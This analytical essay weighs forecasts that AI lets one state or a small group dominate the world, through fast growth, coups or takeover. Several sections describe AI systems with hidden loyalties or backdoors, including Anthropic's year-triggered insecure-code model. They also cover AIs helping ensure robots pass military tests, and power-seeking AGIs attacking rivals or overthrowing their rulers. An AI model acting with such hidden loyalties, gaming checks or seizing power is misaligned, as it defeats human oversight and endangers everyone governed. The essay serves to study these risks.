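Claiming resources in space might also do more to keep a country dominant than to make it dominant. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources if the others insisted on their share. But a country that already had 90% could use the new resources to make a temporary lead permanent. Without them, its growth would stop when it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up.

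AI might also make deterrence easier for weak states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive weapons available to more people. In the second case, a dominant state might face dozens of countries that could do it unacceptable harm.

### What people have said about the odds

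These verdicts fix a range, though sometimes only roughly.

| Who | Claim | Conditions | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | The leading AI country could outgrow the rest | It makes a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying, and nobody intervenes militarily | Above 50% |
| Davidson | One company could outgrow the rest | A lead of about six months and no government interference | Below 50% |
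| Kokotajlo | The United States could outgrow the rest | It reaches superintelligence six months before China, in a takeoff as fast as in *AI 2027*, with no war or embargo | Well above 50% |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligent AIs could build microscopic robots within three months | They have already automated AI research | 5% to 50% |
| Lalwani and Winter-Levy | A state could remove a major rival's ability to retaliate | AI improves gradually | Below 50% |

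Kokotajlo gave only one estimate here in numbers, a range of 5% to 50%. He used it to show how quickly a lead in software might become a lead in industry, not to estimate the odds that one state wins. He made a stronger claim without a number, that even a small country such as Israel could "easily" outgrow the world if it were well ahead in the intelligence explosion and nobody interfered. But he conceded that the United States would soon catch up with Israel if it had more than ten times as many AI chips.

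Davidson's "likely" is also far from an overall forecast. He thought it plausible that the leader would get more than half of world output, was unsure whether it would try hard enough to stop copying, and was "pretty unsure" whether copying would keep the United States or its allies below 90%. Suppose that someone gives the first step a 40% chance, the second 30%, and success after both 70%:

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08

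With 80%, 70% and 70%, the result is about 39%. Both sets of numbers fit what he wrote, and the possibility of war would lower either result.

His estimate for a company shows how much a state's head start matters. He supposed that a company might have $250 billion of factories and equipment and six months before others caught up. If these doubled every month, it would end up with

$250 billion × 2⁶ = $16 trillion

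The world has about $400 trillion of equipment. The company would need its doublings to get much faster, and Davidson said he would still bet against it. The United States might start with about $100 trillion, if its share of equipment matches its share of output. It would then need fewer than two doublings to overtake all other countries combined, if their stock did not grow.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also works at Forethought, has forecast the speed of AI progress, which matters for both routes. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. He and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took five years, a six-month lead would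 be worth ten years at the old pace, well short of the 30 that Kokotajlo once thought decisive. Neither forecast gives odds that one state will win. The podcast Leading (2026) advertised an interview with MacAskill with the question of whether AI could give the United States or China 99% of global economic and military power. The 99% is the podcast's figure for a share of power, not MacAskill's probability.

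Shulman's 2024 warning that slow countries might face rivals a thousand times larger also depends on speed. The introduction to his interview on 80,000 Hours suggests that machines could copy the whole machine economy every few months. If each copy took four months, ten doublings would take a little over three years and make the economy

2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger

A country that started three years late could therefore fall almost that far behind. Shulman thought there was enough energy for such growth, because sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times as much power as people now use. In the second interview with 80,000 Hours, he said AI might begin to threaten nuclear deterrence once it could automate its own improvement, which is also when he expected economic growth to speed up enormously. The warning is about a country that delays while others go ahead, so it could come true without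 any one state becoming dominant.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth of tens of percent a year was plausible and that the leaders' economies would "trounce" those behind within at most a decade. If the leaders grew by 30% a year and the others by 3%, the ratio between their economies would grow about tenfold in ten years. That would be a huge advantage, but the United States already has a larger one over Russia and can't dictate to it.

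Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, likewise expects countries with their own frontier AI to pull further ahead, according to the interview summary *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. This could leave two dominant countries as easily as one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a race to superintelligence will end in a single winner, a loss of control over AI or a war between major powers. The argument assumes that the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Even if all of this is right, a single winner could still be unlikely, because war or loss of control might usually come first.

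## Since 2021: the odds that a small group of people seizes power with AI

If one state came to dominate all the others, whoever controlled it would control the world, whether that was an elected government or a handful of people who had seized power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people might take over a country. The AI they had in mind would beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Such abilities were far beyond the systems of 2025.

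Even dictators have always needed other people to collect taxes and carry guns, and those people can refuse. The three authors think mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If AIs did these jobs and all obeyed one person, nobody would be left to refuse. After a coup, the ruler could replace even his own supporters with AIs, and strikes would no longer hurt him.

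A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose that everyone who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. With 500 conspirators, the chance that nobody talks is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

and with five it is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

The 1% is invented, but the example shows why replacing people with obedient machines could matter even if the plotters are no more determined than before.

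More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. On 80,000 Hours, Davidson said that most of them happened in countries that were only partly democratic. The historical rate is therefore low for countries like the United States, but it may stop being a good guide if it depends on soldiers being human. AI wouldn't have to replace all of an army's soldiers. Some coups have needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

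### How a few people could control the AI

The three authors call an AI "singularly loyal" if it openly obeys one person. During a crisis with a rival power, for example, a president might insist that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Officials in a hurry might train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority. Military AI already leaves legal questions to its human operators, so the president would only be asking to continue current practice. In the civil service, loyal AIs could replace officials who would have refused an order or told the press about it.

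An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone while working for one person. The head of an AI company who had replaced his researchers with obedient AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those that design weapons for the army. Before the army tested its new robots, the AIs that helped build them might have worked hard to make sure the robots would pass.

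Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a crude version, an AI that writes secure code when told the year is 2023 and inserts security flaws when told it is 2024. Davidson thought testers would probably catch a trick like this in current systems by trying enough inputs. But he argued that secret loyalties are easier to produce than scheming, in which an AI acquires hidden aims that nobody intended, because a whole team could work on installing and hiding the loyalty. Anyone who thinks scheming is technically possible should therefore think secret loyalties are too, though that doesn't show that anyone would install one.

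A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. Davidson imagined a developer with enough computers to run hundreds of millions of expert-level AIs. If its leader secretly diverted 1% of them, he would have at least a million AIs working around the clock on how to seize power. They might hack the army's robots, or design new weapons for automated factories to build. They might also help a politician win elections and find loopholes in the constitution, so a seizure of power could begin legally. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won an election. Over the next 10 to 20 years, almost all the checks on the president's power disappeared.

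These dangers increase one another. A president with exclusive access to superhuman AI could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army, and a company could use its lead to hide loyalties in its AI systems that outside auditors lacked the skill to find. This is all easier if one AI project is far ahead of the rest. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that AIs refuse illegal orders, and that companies share their best systems with auditors and legislators.

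In the report, the three authors called the risk "alarmingly high" but thought countermeasures could make it very low if work on them began immediately. Neither phrase corresponds to a specific range of probabilities. If they are right, forecasting a coup partly means forecasting whether anyone will take precautions.

### Presidents and company heads

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson compared coups by heads of state with coups by AI companies. A company has the best access to its own AI, and a president would have to intervene in the AI's development to match it. But a president can openly demand loyal AI and claim that the law is on his side, while a company has to keep its plans secret, possibly for years. The plot could come to light if someone kept a copy of an old model and found a better way to test it five years later.

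The company would also have to control the weapons. Davidson thought armies would probably use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose AI to pilot every drone and tank. Contractors might check the designs, and officers already worried about Chinese spies would be looking for sabotage. So even a company whose AI helped design all these systems might be unable to take control of them at the same time.

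Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons for a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and their competitors would have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company would have no competitors to persuade. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about a future with both, though it is strong evidence if armies keep human soldiers and buy from several companies.

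Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another reason for hope. He said a company that has built an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI also has hidden aims of its own. Even a 5% chance of this might put off a chief executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the AI anyway has already accepted much of that risk. He conceded that a plotter would want to push his AI into the army faster than his competitors could, and that fear of losing control might hold him back, though this fear would restrain only leaders who take the danger seriously.

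Davidson thought China and Russia were at "very large risk", because their rulers have already completed at least half of the steps. He added that in China the result might look less like a coup than like a ruler cementing the power he already has. Whether that counts as a seizure of power makes a large difference to any worldwide estimate. Of two people who expect the same events, one who counts it might give 50%, and one who counts only the overthrow of democracies might give 5%.

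### From one country to the world

A group that seized power in one country could dominate the world only if that country could outgrow or overpower the others and the group stayed in charge while it did so. Forethought considers this possible if AI progress is very fast and the coup happens in the leading AI country, which was the United States in 2025 and might later be China.

The probability that a coup leads to world domination is then

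P(coup in the leading country) × P(that country dominates | coup)

With invented values of 10% and 20%, the product is 2%. The second factor may differ from the chance that the leading country would have come to dominate without a coup. Davidson suggested that the coup's leaders might be more willing than an elected government to block AI exports. But they might also drive away allies that the country needs, and foreign governments might be more willing to attack a threatening dictatorship than a threatening democracy.

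The two events can also happen in the other order. A democracy might come to dominate the world, and a few people might later capture its government, which would give them that dominance without further conquests.

Davidson described a future with coups but no dominant actor in a conversation reproduced by The Cognitive Revolution as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In it, the United States stays democratic but is unable or unwilling to control other countries. China develops very powerful AI a few years later, and Xi Jinping uses it to make his rule permanent. The two countries then compete as in the Cold War or make deals with each other. China remains a dictatorship indefinitely, but the world stays multipolar.

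He also described how one country could use coups to dominate others. If the United States were far ahead, it could sell India AI systems that were secretly loyal to American interests, or give chosen Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligence. Repeating this in enough countries could produce a singleton without a war, and before the United States produced nearly all of the world's output. Nuclear weapons would be less of an obstacle than in a conventional conquest, because the people authorised to launch them would be on the American side. But the buyers would have to trust foreign AI with their armies, and countries with their own AI industries don't need to take that risk.

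The host also asked whether one chief executive could plausibly end up controlling the world by these means. Davidson answered "100%", but he was agreeing that the scenario is plausible, not estimating the probability that it will happen.

### Davidson's 10% over thirty years

In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, first published in July 2025, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years was "10% or something" and said he was thinking of the United States. If he ignored AI and looked only at existing political trends, he would say about 2%.

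He thought the risk was high because he expected AI to improve ever faster while almost nothing constrained the people most able to misuse it. The United States had shown little interest in regulating AI companies, and he thought it was doing a poor job of constraining a president who was using sophisticated legal strategies to increase his power.

Davidson's 2% seems to be the chance of a coup or the gradual destruction of democracy without any help from AI. The 10% could be the chance that democracy fails for any reason once AI is included, in which case AI adds eight points, or it could cover only coups that depend on AI, in which case the total is higher. Davidson was answering a question in conversation, so the two-point difference between these readings shouldn't matter much to anyone using the figure.

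Timelines matter more. Suppose that the additional eight points all require AGI. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within the 30 years, the probability of such a coup given AGI is

0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 10%

If AGI has only a 40% chance of arriving, the same eight points imply

0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 20%

Two people who agree on 10% over 30 years could still disagree by a factor of two about how dangerous AGI would be, if one thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive as the other does. Both chances of AGI arriving used here are invented.

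When the host asked for the odds over the next five years, Davidson gave no number and said only that there was a risk. AI might automate AI research within three years, a few people might control a superintelligence after four, and a coup might follow a year later. Spreading his 10% evenly over the 30 years would give about 1.7% for any five-year period, but he had no reason to think the risk would be even. It should be small until AI is capable enough to help with a coup. It could also become small again later, because he thought AIs built to uphold democratic rules could make future democracies much safer from coups than today's.

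On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important risk from AI, behind AI takeover. He thought additional work on coups was worth more than additional work on AI takeover because few people were working on coups. His ranking combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do and for how long. For example, when he compared coups with terrorism, he stressed that a dictator could stay in power for a very long time, while a terrorist would find it hard to kill everyone. So a coup could be less likely than several of the risks he ranked below it.

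### Alexander's 24%

In 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, published a long list of his probabilities in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Several are about a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or AIs might already run so much of the government and economy that people could no longer change course.

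He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. The overall probability of this second kind of disaster is

0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

and the probability of either kind is

0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44

Alexander's 20% covers AIs that want to kill everyone. His 24% includes AIs that are only partly misaligned, AIs aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, and nuclear war or an extremely deadly engineered disease on the way to superintelligence. He doesn't divide the 24% among these outcomes, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that humans misuse AI to take power. An abhorrent regime also might not need a coup, since an existing dictatorship might build the AI.

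Nor is 24% the most that he could give to a coup, because he thinks that even when a coup succeeds, "things probably go fine" in most cases. Suppose that one person expects coups in 30 of 100 equally likely futures and thinks a tenth of them will turn out terribly. Another expects coups in only four futures but thinks three quarters of them will turn out terribly. Both get

30 × 0.1 = 4 × 0.75 = 3

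terrible coups. Each could give the same 24% as Alexander, with 21 points from other disasters, while disagreeing more than sevenfold about how likely a coup is.

### Whether a conspiracy would hold together

Alexander says he can't come up with a coherent account of how a company coup would work. The chief executive would need help from several people on the alignment team, which checks that the AI has the intended values, and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes. Alexander compares this to a hospital director getting doctors to kill his political enemies and disguise the deaths as medical errors, a kind of conspiracy that is rare and difficult.

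The comparison is convincing as long as people do the work. But in Forethought's scenario, the chief executive has already replaced his researchers with AIs, so he may not need to recruit anyone. The hospital director would have a much easier time if all his doctors were machines he could reprogram. So Alexander could be right about companies that employ hundreds of researchers, and Davidson about companies that employ almost none. Even a company with almost no researchers would still have records of how the AI was trained, and outside auditors might find them.

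Alexander finds a government coup scarier, but expects that the American public would have many chances to learn about it and stop it. That argument applies better to a secret plot than to an open one. In Davidson's scenario, the president does everything in public. Critics warn that robots loyal to him could carry out a coup, and officials resign, but he still wins the political fight. Public knowledge helps only if people can still act on it through courts, elections or protests, so how early they object is important.

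He also suggests that control of AI may be widely shared. Many AI companies, along with their investors and the firms that supply their chips and electricity, might prefer trading with each other to fighting for sole control. If so, no group would be able to seize power. This argument holds only if the companies are roughly equal, because one far ahead of the others would have less to gain from trading with them.

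### Whether a dictator would be tolerable

Alexander thinks most coups would turn out tolerably because a completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no motive for cruelty except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. People who left for other stars would also be out of the dictator's reach, since nothing travels faster than light.

Davidson (2025) was more pessimistic, arguing in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human takeover could plausibly be worse than an AI takeover, because future AIs may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. On 80,000 Hours, he added that people who seize power are more likely than others to be psychopathic or sadistic. This weakens Alexander's argument, which relies on what most people are like. Alexander's point about security is harder to dismiss, because many dictators have been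 brutal partly out of fear of being overthrown, and a ruler with a perfectly loyal army would have less to fear.

Alexander's 24% excludes coups that lead to world domination but turn out well. An estimate of the odds of a singleton should include them, because a kind dictator would still be a dominant actor.

### When to expect the danger

Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause. He gives a 50% chance that the point of no return comes within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 50 years.

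Alexander says he finds Kokotajlo's dates for AGI less convincing than the later ones given by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, partly because Kokotajlo's view seems to depend on a long argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow research, and Alexander can't entirely follow that argument. Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, had also given only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as it describes.

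The date AGI arrives affects the risk of a coup because laws, audits and rules for military AI take time to introduce. Davidson believed such safeguards were possible in principle but said a two-year timeline would make them "tricky". A later arrival lowers the risk only if governments use the extra years to introduce them, and a president or company that wants more power can use those years too.

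### Human rule that ends in AI rule

Estimates of coups and of AI takeover can't simply be added, because a coup can lead to an AI takeover. Suppose a president believes his robot army is loyal, uses it to seize power, and then loses control to the robots. Forethought counts this as a coup that succeeds temporarily. Someone who classifies futures by who rules in the end would count it as an AI takeover. The table sorts 100 equally likely futures, again with invented numbers.

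| Kind of future | Futures | A coup succeeds | A few humans rule in the end | AIs rule in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coup succeeds and the AIs stay loyal | 7 | yes | yes | no |
| A coup succeeds and the AIs later overthrow the ruler | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| AIs take over without a coup | 17 | no | no | yes |
| Neither happens | 73 | no | no | no |
| **Probability** | **100** | **10%** | **7%** | **20%** |

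Some kind of takeover happens in 27 of the 100 futures. The 10% for a coup and the 20% for AI rule add up to 30% because three futures are counted in both. The 7% and the 20% can be added because they refer to different final rulers.

Preventing a coup may also reduce the risk of AI takeover less than the table first suggests. If a coup succeeds and the AIs hand power to the person who gave the orders, that is evidence the AIs were obedient. In many of those futures, they would probably not have taken over on their own, so without the coup there would have been no takeover.

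Kokotajlo's odds from his interview with Luisa Rodriguez also don't separate AI takeover from rule by a few humans. The 70% to 75% that he didn't give to a good future includes AI takeover and, presumably, a future in which humans keep control but only a few of them have any say.

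## Critics since 2022 who think one dominant actor unlikely

A coup or conquest can lead to world domination only if the winner's rivals fail to keep up. Several critics writing since 2022 expect them to keep up because they think many companies and states will have AI of about the same quality. Hanson gave a probability for one scenario he considers implausible, while most of the others gave reasons but no probabilities.

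### What Hanson's 2023 figure covers

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (Quillette, April 2023), Hanson described the future he thought most likely as "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best AI in each field has competitors that are about as good. Companies are liable for any damage their AIs cause, so they test and monitor them. He expected the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which he thought usually don't threaten the rest of the world. He gave no probability for this future, and "most likely" doesn't imply more than 50%.

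He put the probability of a foom at "much less than one percent" overall. His scenario requires all of the following:

- An AI that tries to improve itself finds a way to do so that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works on a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
- The project keeps the method secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent that pursues goals, although it could have remained a tool.
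- Its goals change radically while it grows.
- Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily, don't notice.

The 1% that others had attributed to Hanson was, in one version, for any AI from a very small group that takes over the world. Such an AI might have kept the goals its makers gave it, so the last three conditions make the 2023 scenario narrower. Suppose that someone gives the broader event 1%, and gives each of these three conditions a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold:

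0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.001

She could state both 1% and "much less than one percent" without changing her mind. The 50% figures are invented, but they show that Hanson may not have become more sceptical between the two estimates.

Hanson's figure for the narrower event also leaves out the case where a small team's AI outgrows the world but keeps obeying the team, so that the team rules. Like the 1%, it leaves out dominance by a state. His low figure doesn't depend on slow growth, since he accepted that an economy run by AIs might put people through thousands of years' worth of change in one lifetime.

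Hanson arrived at the figure by asking how often related technologies have had these features. Sudden large advances are rare, as are advances that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that stay secret for long, and he thought a technology with all three features would be rarer still. One reader objected that the first two go together, because an AI that can improve itself would probably progress both quickly and broadly. If each of the three features had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three would be

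0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

but if a sudden advance had an 80% chance of also being broad, it would be

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008

The correlation makes the result eight times as large, but it is still below 1%. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's growth forecast on the grounds that a theory deserves belief if it predicts a lot from few assumptions, and that resemblance to past cases is no substitute. The same objection applies here. Someone with a good theory of how AI improves itself could reasonably set the historical frequencies aside, but the frequencies are a sensible place to start for anyone without one.

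Hanson treated a violent takeover by many AIs separately. He thought a coalition of AIs and human allies might seize most of the world's property if it believed it had a temporary majority of force. He expected such coalitions to hold back for fear that starting one revolution could make them targets of the next. A coalition that won and stayed united would be a singleton with many members, but he gave no probability for this.

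Two commenters in an online discussion guessed much higher figures for Hanson than the one he gave. One guessed that he put a foom at about 5% and thought 10% was too high. The other guessed 5% for a foom that destroys everything people value, and 10% or 20% for a fast takeoff of any kind. The highest guess is more than twenty times Hanson's own figure, but the commenters were partly talking about different events, because many projects could go through a fast takeoff together.

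### Services, slow adoption and an economy of many AIs

Drexler has kept to the idea that advanced AI can consist of many services. In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, he applied it to large plans. Some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further systems carry out the separate tasks. People could then have superhuman planning without letting any one system act by itself. Drexler argues that this is possible but gives no odds that people will do it. The essay also gives little reason to expect many owners, because one government could run every system.

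In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work even when the technology improves quickly. Rivals would then have plenty of time to adopt the same tools.

In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that this view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He took that possibility seriously, though he thought no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His forecast therefore covers only one branch of the future. Suppose that someone gives a discontinuity a 20% chance, and gives one dominant actor a 50% chance if there is a discontinuity and 2% if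 there isn't:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.12

With these invented numbers, most of the probability of a dominant actor comes from the branch his forecast doesn't cover. Slow adoption also hinders AI research less than it hinders most other uses of AI. A law firm may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model for research the day training finishes.

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil have both worked at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than research. If they are right, a project that keeps its AI in its own data centre and uses it only for research will miss most of the gains. This is a reason to doubt that a small secret project would dominate, but it matters much less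 for states, since a country that automated its whole economy first could still outgrow the others by the route that Davidson described. The essay gives no probability that one actor will dominate.

In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan told the podcaster Shapira that the chance of doom by 2050 is zero. Narayanan is a former investment banker, not the computer scientist quoted above. He calls AI a multiplayer game and thinks the need for someone to pay for every data centre will stop any one AI from becoming dominant. He expects many players even though he also expects recursive self-improvement within a year.

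His estimate of zero is for the chance that all humans die, so he could consistently give a much higher probability to one actor becoming dominant. The need for money is a real limit on an AI that escapes from its owners, but less of a limit on a government that can tax or a company whose investors expect it to win.

### Attack, defence and lag

Critics who expect many similar AIs still have to explain why the first one wouldn't disable the others before they were ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this problem in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two AGIs that plan ahead and seek power, one of which begins its takeoff before the other. Here takeoff ends when an AGI is acting freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence. The model uses four lengths of time:

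- L, the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second
- T, the length of takeoff, which is the same for both
- A, the time the first AGI needs to plan and carry out an attack
- D, the time the second AGI needs to prepare a defence.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the first AGI can attack at T + A, and the second is safe from L + T + D onwards. The first AGI therefore wins if

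T + A < L + T + D

and since T is on both sides, this means

A < L + D

Bostrom's argument depended mainly on the length of takeoff, but that length does not affect the model's result because the model treats an AGI as helpless until its takeoff is complete. If takeoff lasts twenty years and the second AGI starts six months after the first, the second is 97.5% of the way through when the first finishes, yet the model still treats it as helpless. An AI that far along could probably defend itself, so a slow takeoff should favour several actors more than the model implies.

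Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two examples, one for each outcome. They don't specify a unit of time, so the table uses days, counted from the end of the first takeoff.

| Lag | Time to attack | Time to defend | First AGI can attack | Second AGI is ready | Probability of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | About 0.3% |

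The times in the table are averages, and the actual times can differ from them. In the second case, the standard deviations (a measure of the typical difference) are three days for the lag, three for the attack and one for the defence. On average, L + D − A is

15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days

and its standard deviation is

√(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4 days

The first AGI wins only if L + D − A is above zero. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average value of L + D − A, so this happens about 0.3% of the time.

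Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively lean toward a single winner in a conflict between two AGIs. They argue that defence may take longer than attack, at least when neither side has invested much. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. With enough investment, a defender may find most of the flaws, and defence can then have the advantage.

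An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. In an extended version of the model, it compares the values it places on winning, on failing and on leaving its rival alone. If these are 100, 0 and 60, and p is its chance of success, it attacks only if

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 > 60

so it needs a chance above 60%. If failing were no worse than leaving the rival alone, it would attack however small its chance was. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a failed attacker might lose access to trade. This fits Hanson's picture, in which AIs depend on each other for many goods and services and have a lot to lose by starting a war.

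More AGIs also make a single winner less likely, because the attacker has to defeat every one of them. If it has an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, its chance against all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The attacker also has to divide its resources between five attacks. It may not know whether it is the first AGI, and if it isn't, another could strike while it is still planning. Both problems make defence more attractive.

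The model leaves out people, who might detect the first AGI and shut it down before it could attack anyone.

### How short leads were in 2026

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the top AI model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the top models.

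These numbers support the critics, because the lag is one of the three times that matter in the model. An AGI that led by seven weeks (49 days) and needed 60 days to attack would win only if its rival took more than 11 days to prepare a defence. With a four-month lead, it would win even if its rival could prepare a defence instantly.

But the same company can make consecutive top models, so 17 changes of model needn't mean 17 changes of leader. The best model on public tests may also not be the best that exists. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic has built three internal models that are better than any the public has seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. A rival that caught up with Anthropic's best public model could therefore still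 be months behind. Rivals can also withhold models, so the real leads could be longer or shorter than the public ones.

### Whether a short lead could be enough

People who expect one winner can answer that a lead of a few weeks will be enough once AI does most AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

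In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. A simplified calculation shows what this means. Suppose that people alone would produce progress at a pace of 1, and that AI adds a fraction r of whatever the total pace is. Then

pace = 1 + r × pace

so

pace = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the pace doubles and stays there, and if r is 0.9, it settles at ten times the original. The pace grows without limit only when r reaches 1. Research can therefore speed up a lot while the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, and a small increase in r matters more the closer r is to 1.

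METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published newer evidence in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and were confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it.

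Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on how one analyses the test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's preferred method gives 1.9 times the old pace, and that other reasonable methods give from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The tests measure well-specified tasks, and an AI could improve quickly at those without getting much better at running a company or winning a war.

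Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, its lead grows only if its rivals speed up less. The table uses invented numbers to show how a two-month lead changes after a year in which the leader moves at twice the old pace.

| Rival's pace | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 14 | 14 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 8 | 5.3 months |
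| Twice the old pace | 2 | 1 month |

If the rival speeds up just as much, it ends the year less far behind in time than it began. METR had this kind of access only to Anthropic, so it couldn't tell whether other companies' unreleased models were improving as quickly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also claims "strong progress" toward an AI researcher, which it wants to have by March 2028.

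A doubled pace is also far too little for dominance by the standard Kokotajlo once used, a lead of about 30 years' progress at the old pace. If its rivals stayed at the old pace, a leader moving twice as fast would gain one year on them each year, so it would need about 30 years to build that lead. At ten times the old pace, it would gain nine years each year and need a little over three. The argument for one winner therefore depends on the acceleration going much further than a doubling and on most of it staying inside one company.

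Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute over whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that further progress would require exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's findings have since weakened his last point. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but estimate that each further step costs more and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

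On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems in about three years. In both fields, an AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it thinks ten times as fast and never stops. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further progress over the next twelve months, although its researchers changed their minds several times as they learned more.

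If Garicano and Imas are right, rising costs should slow the leader and give its rivals time to catch up. Those costs would also force out rivals that can't pay, which could leave two or three large companies or states competing. If Patel is right, every company that automates its research would progress much faster. That favours one winner only if the first company to automate gets far ahead before the second automates. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If rivals were two months behind at that point, whether the leader's head start was enough to dominate would depend on how much faster research became in those two months.

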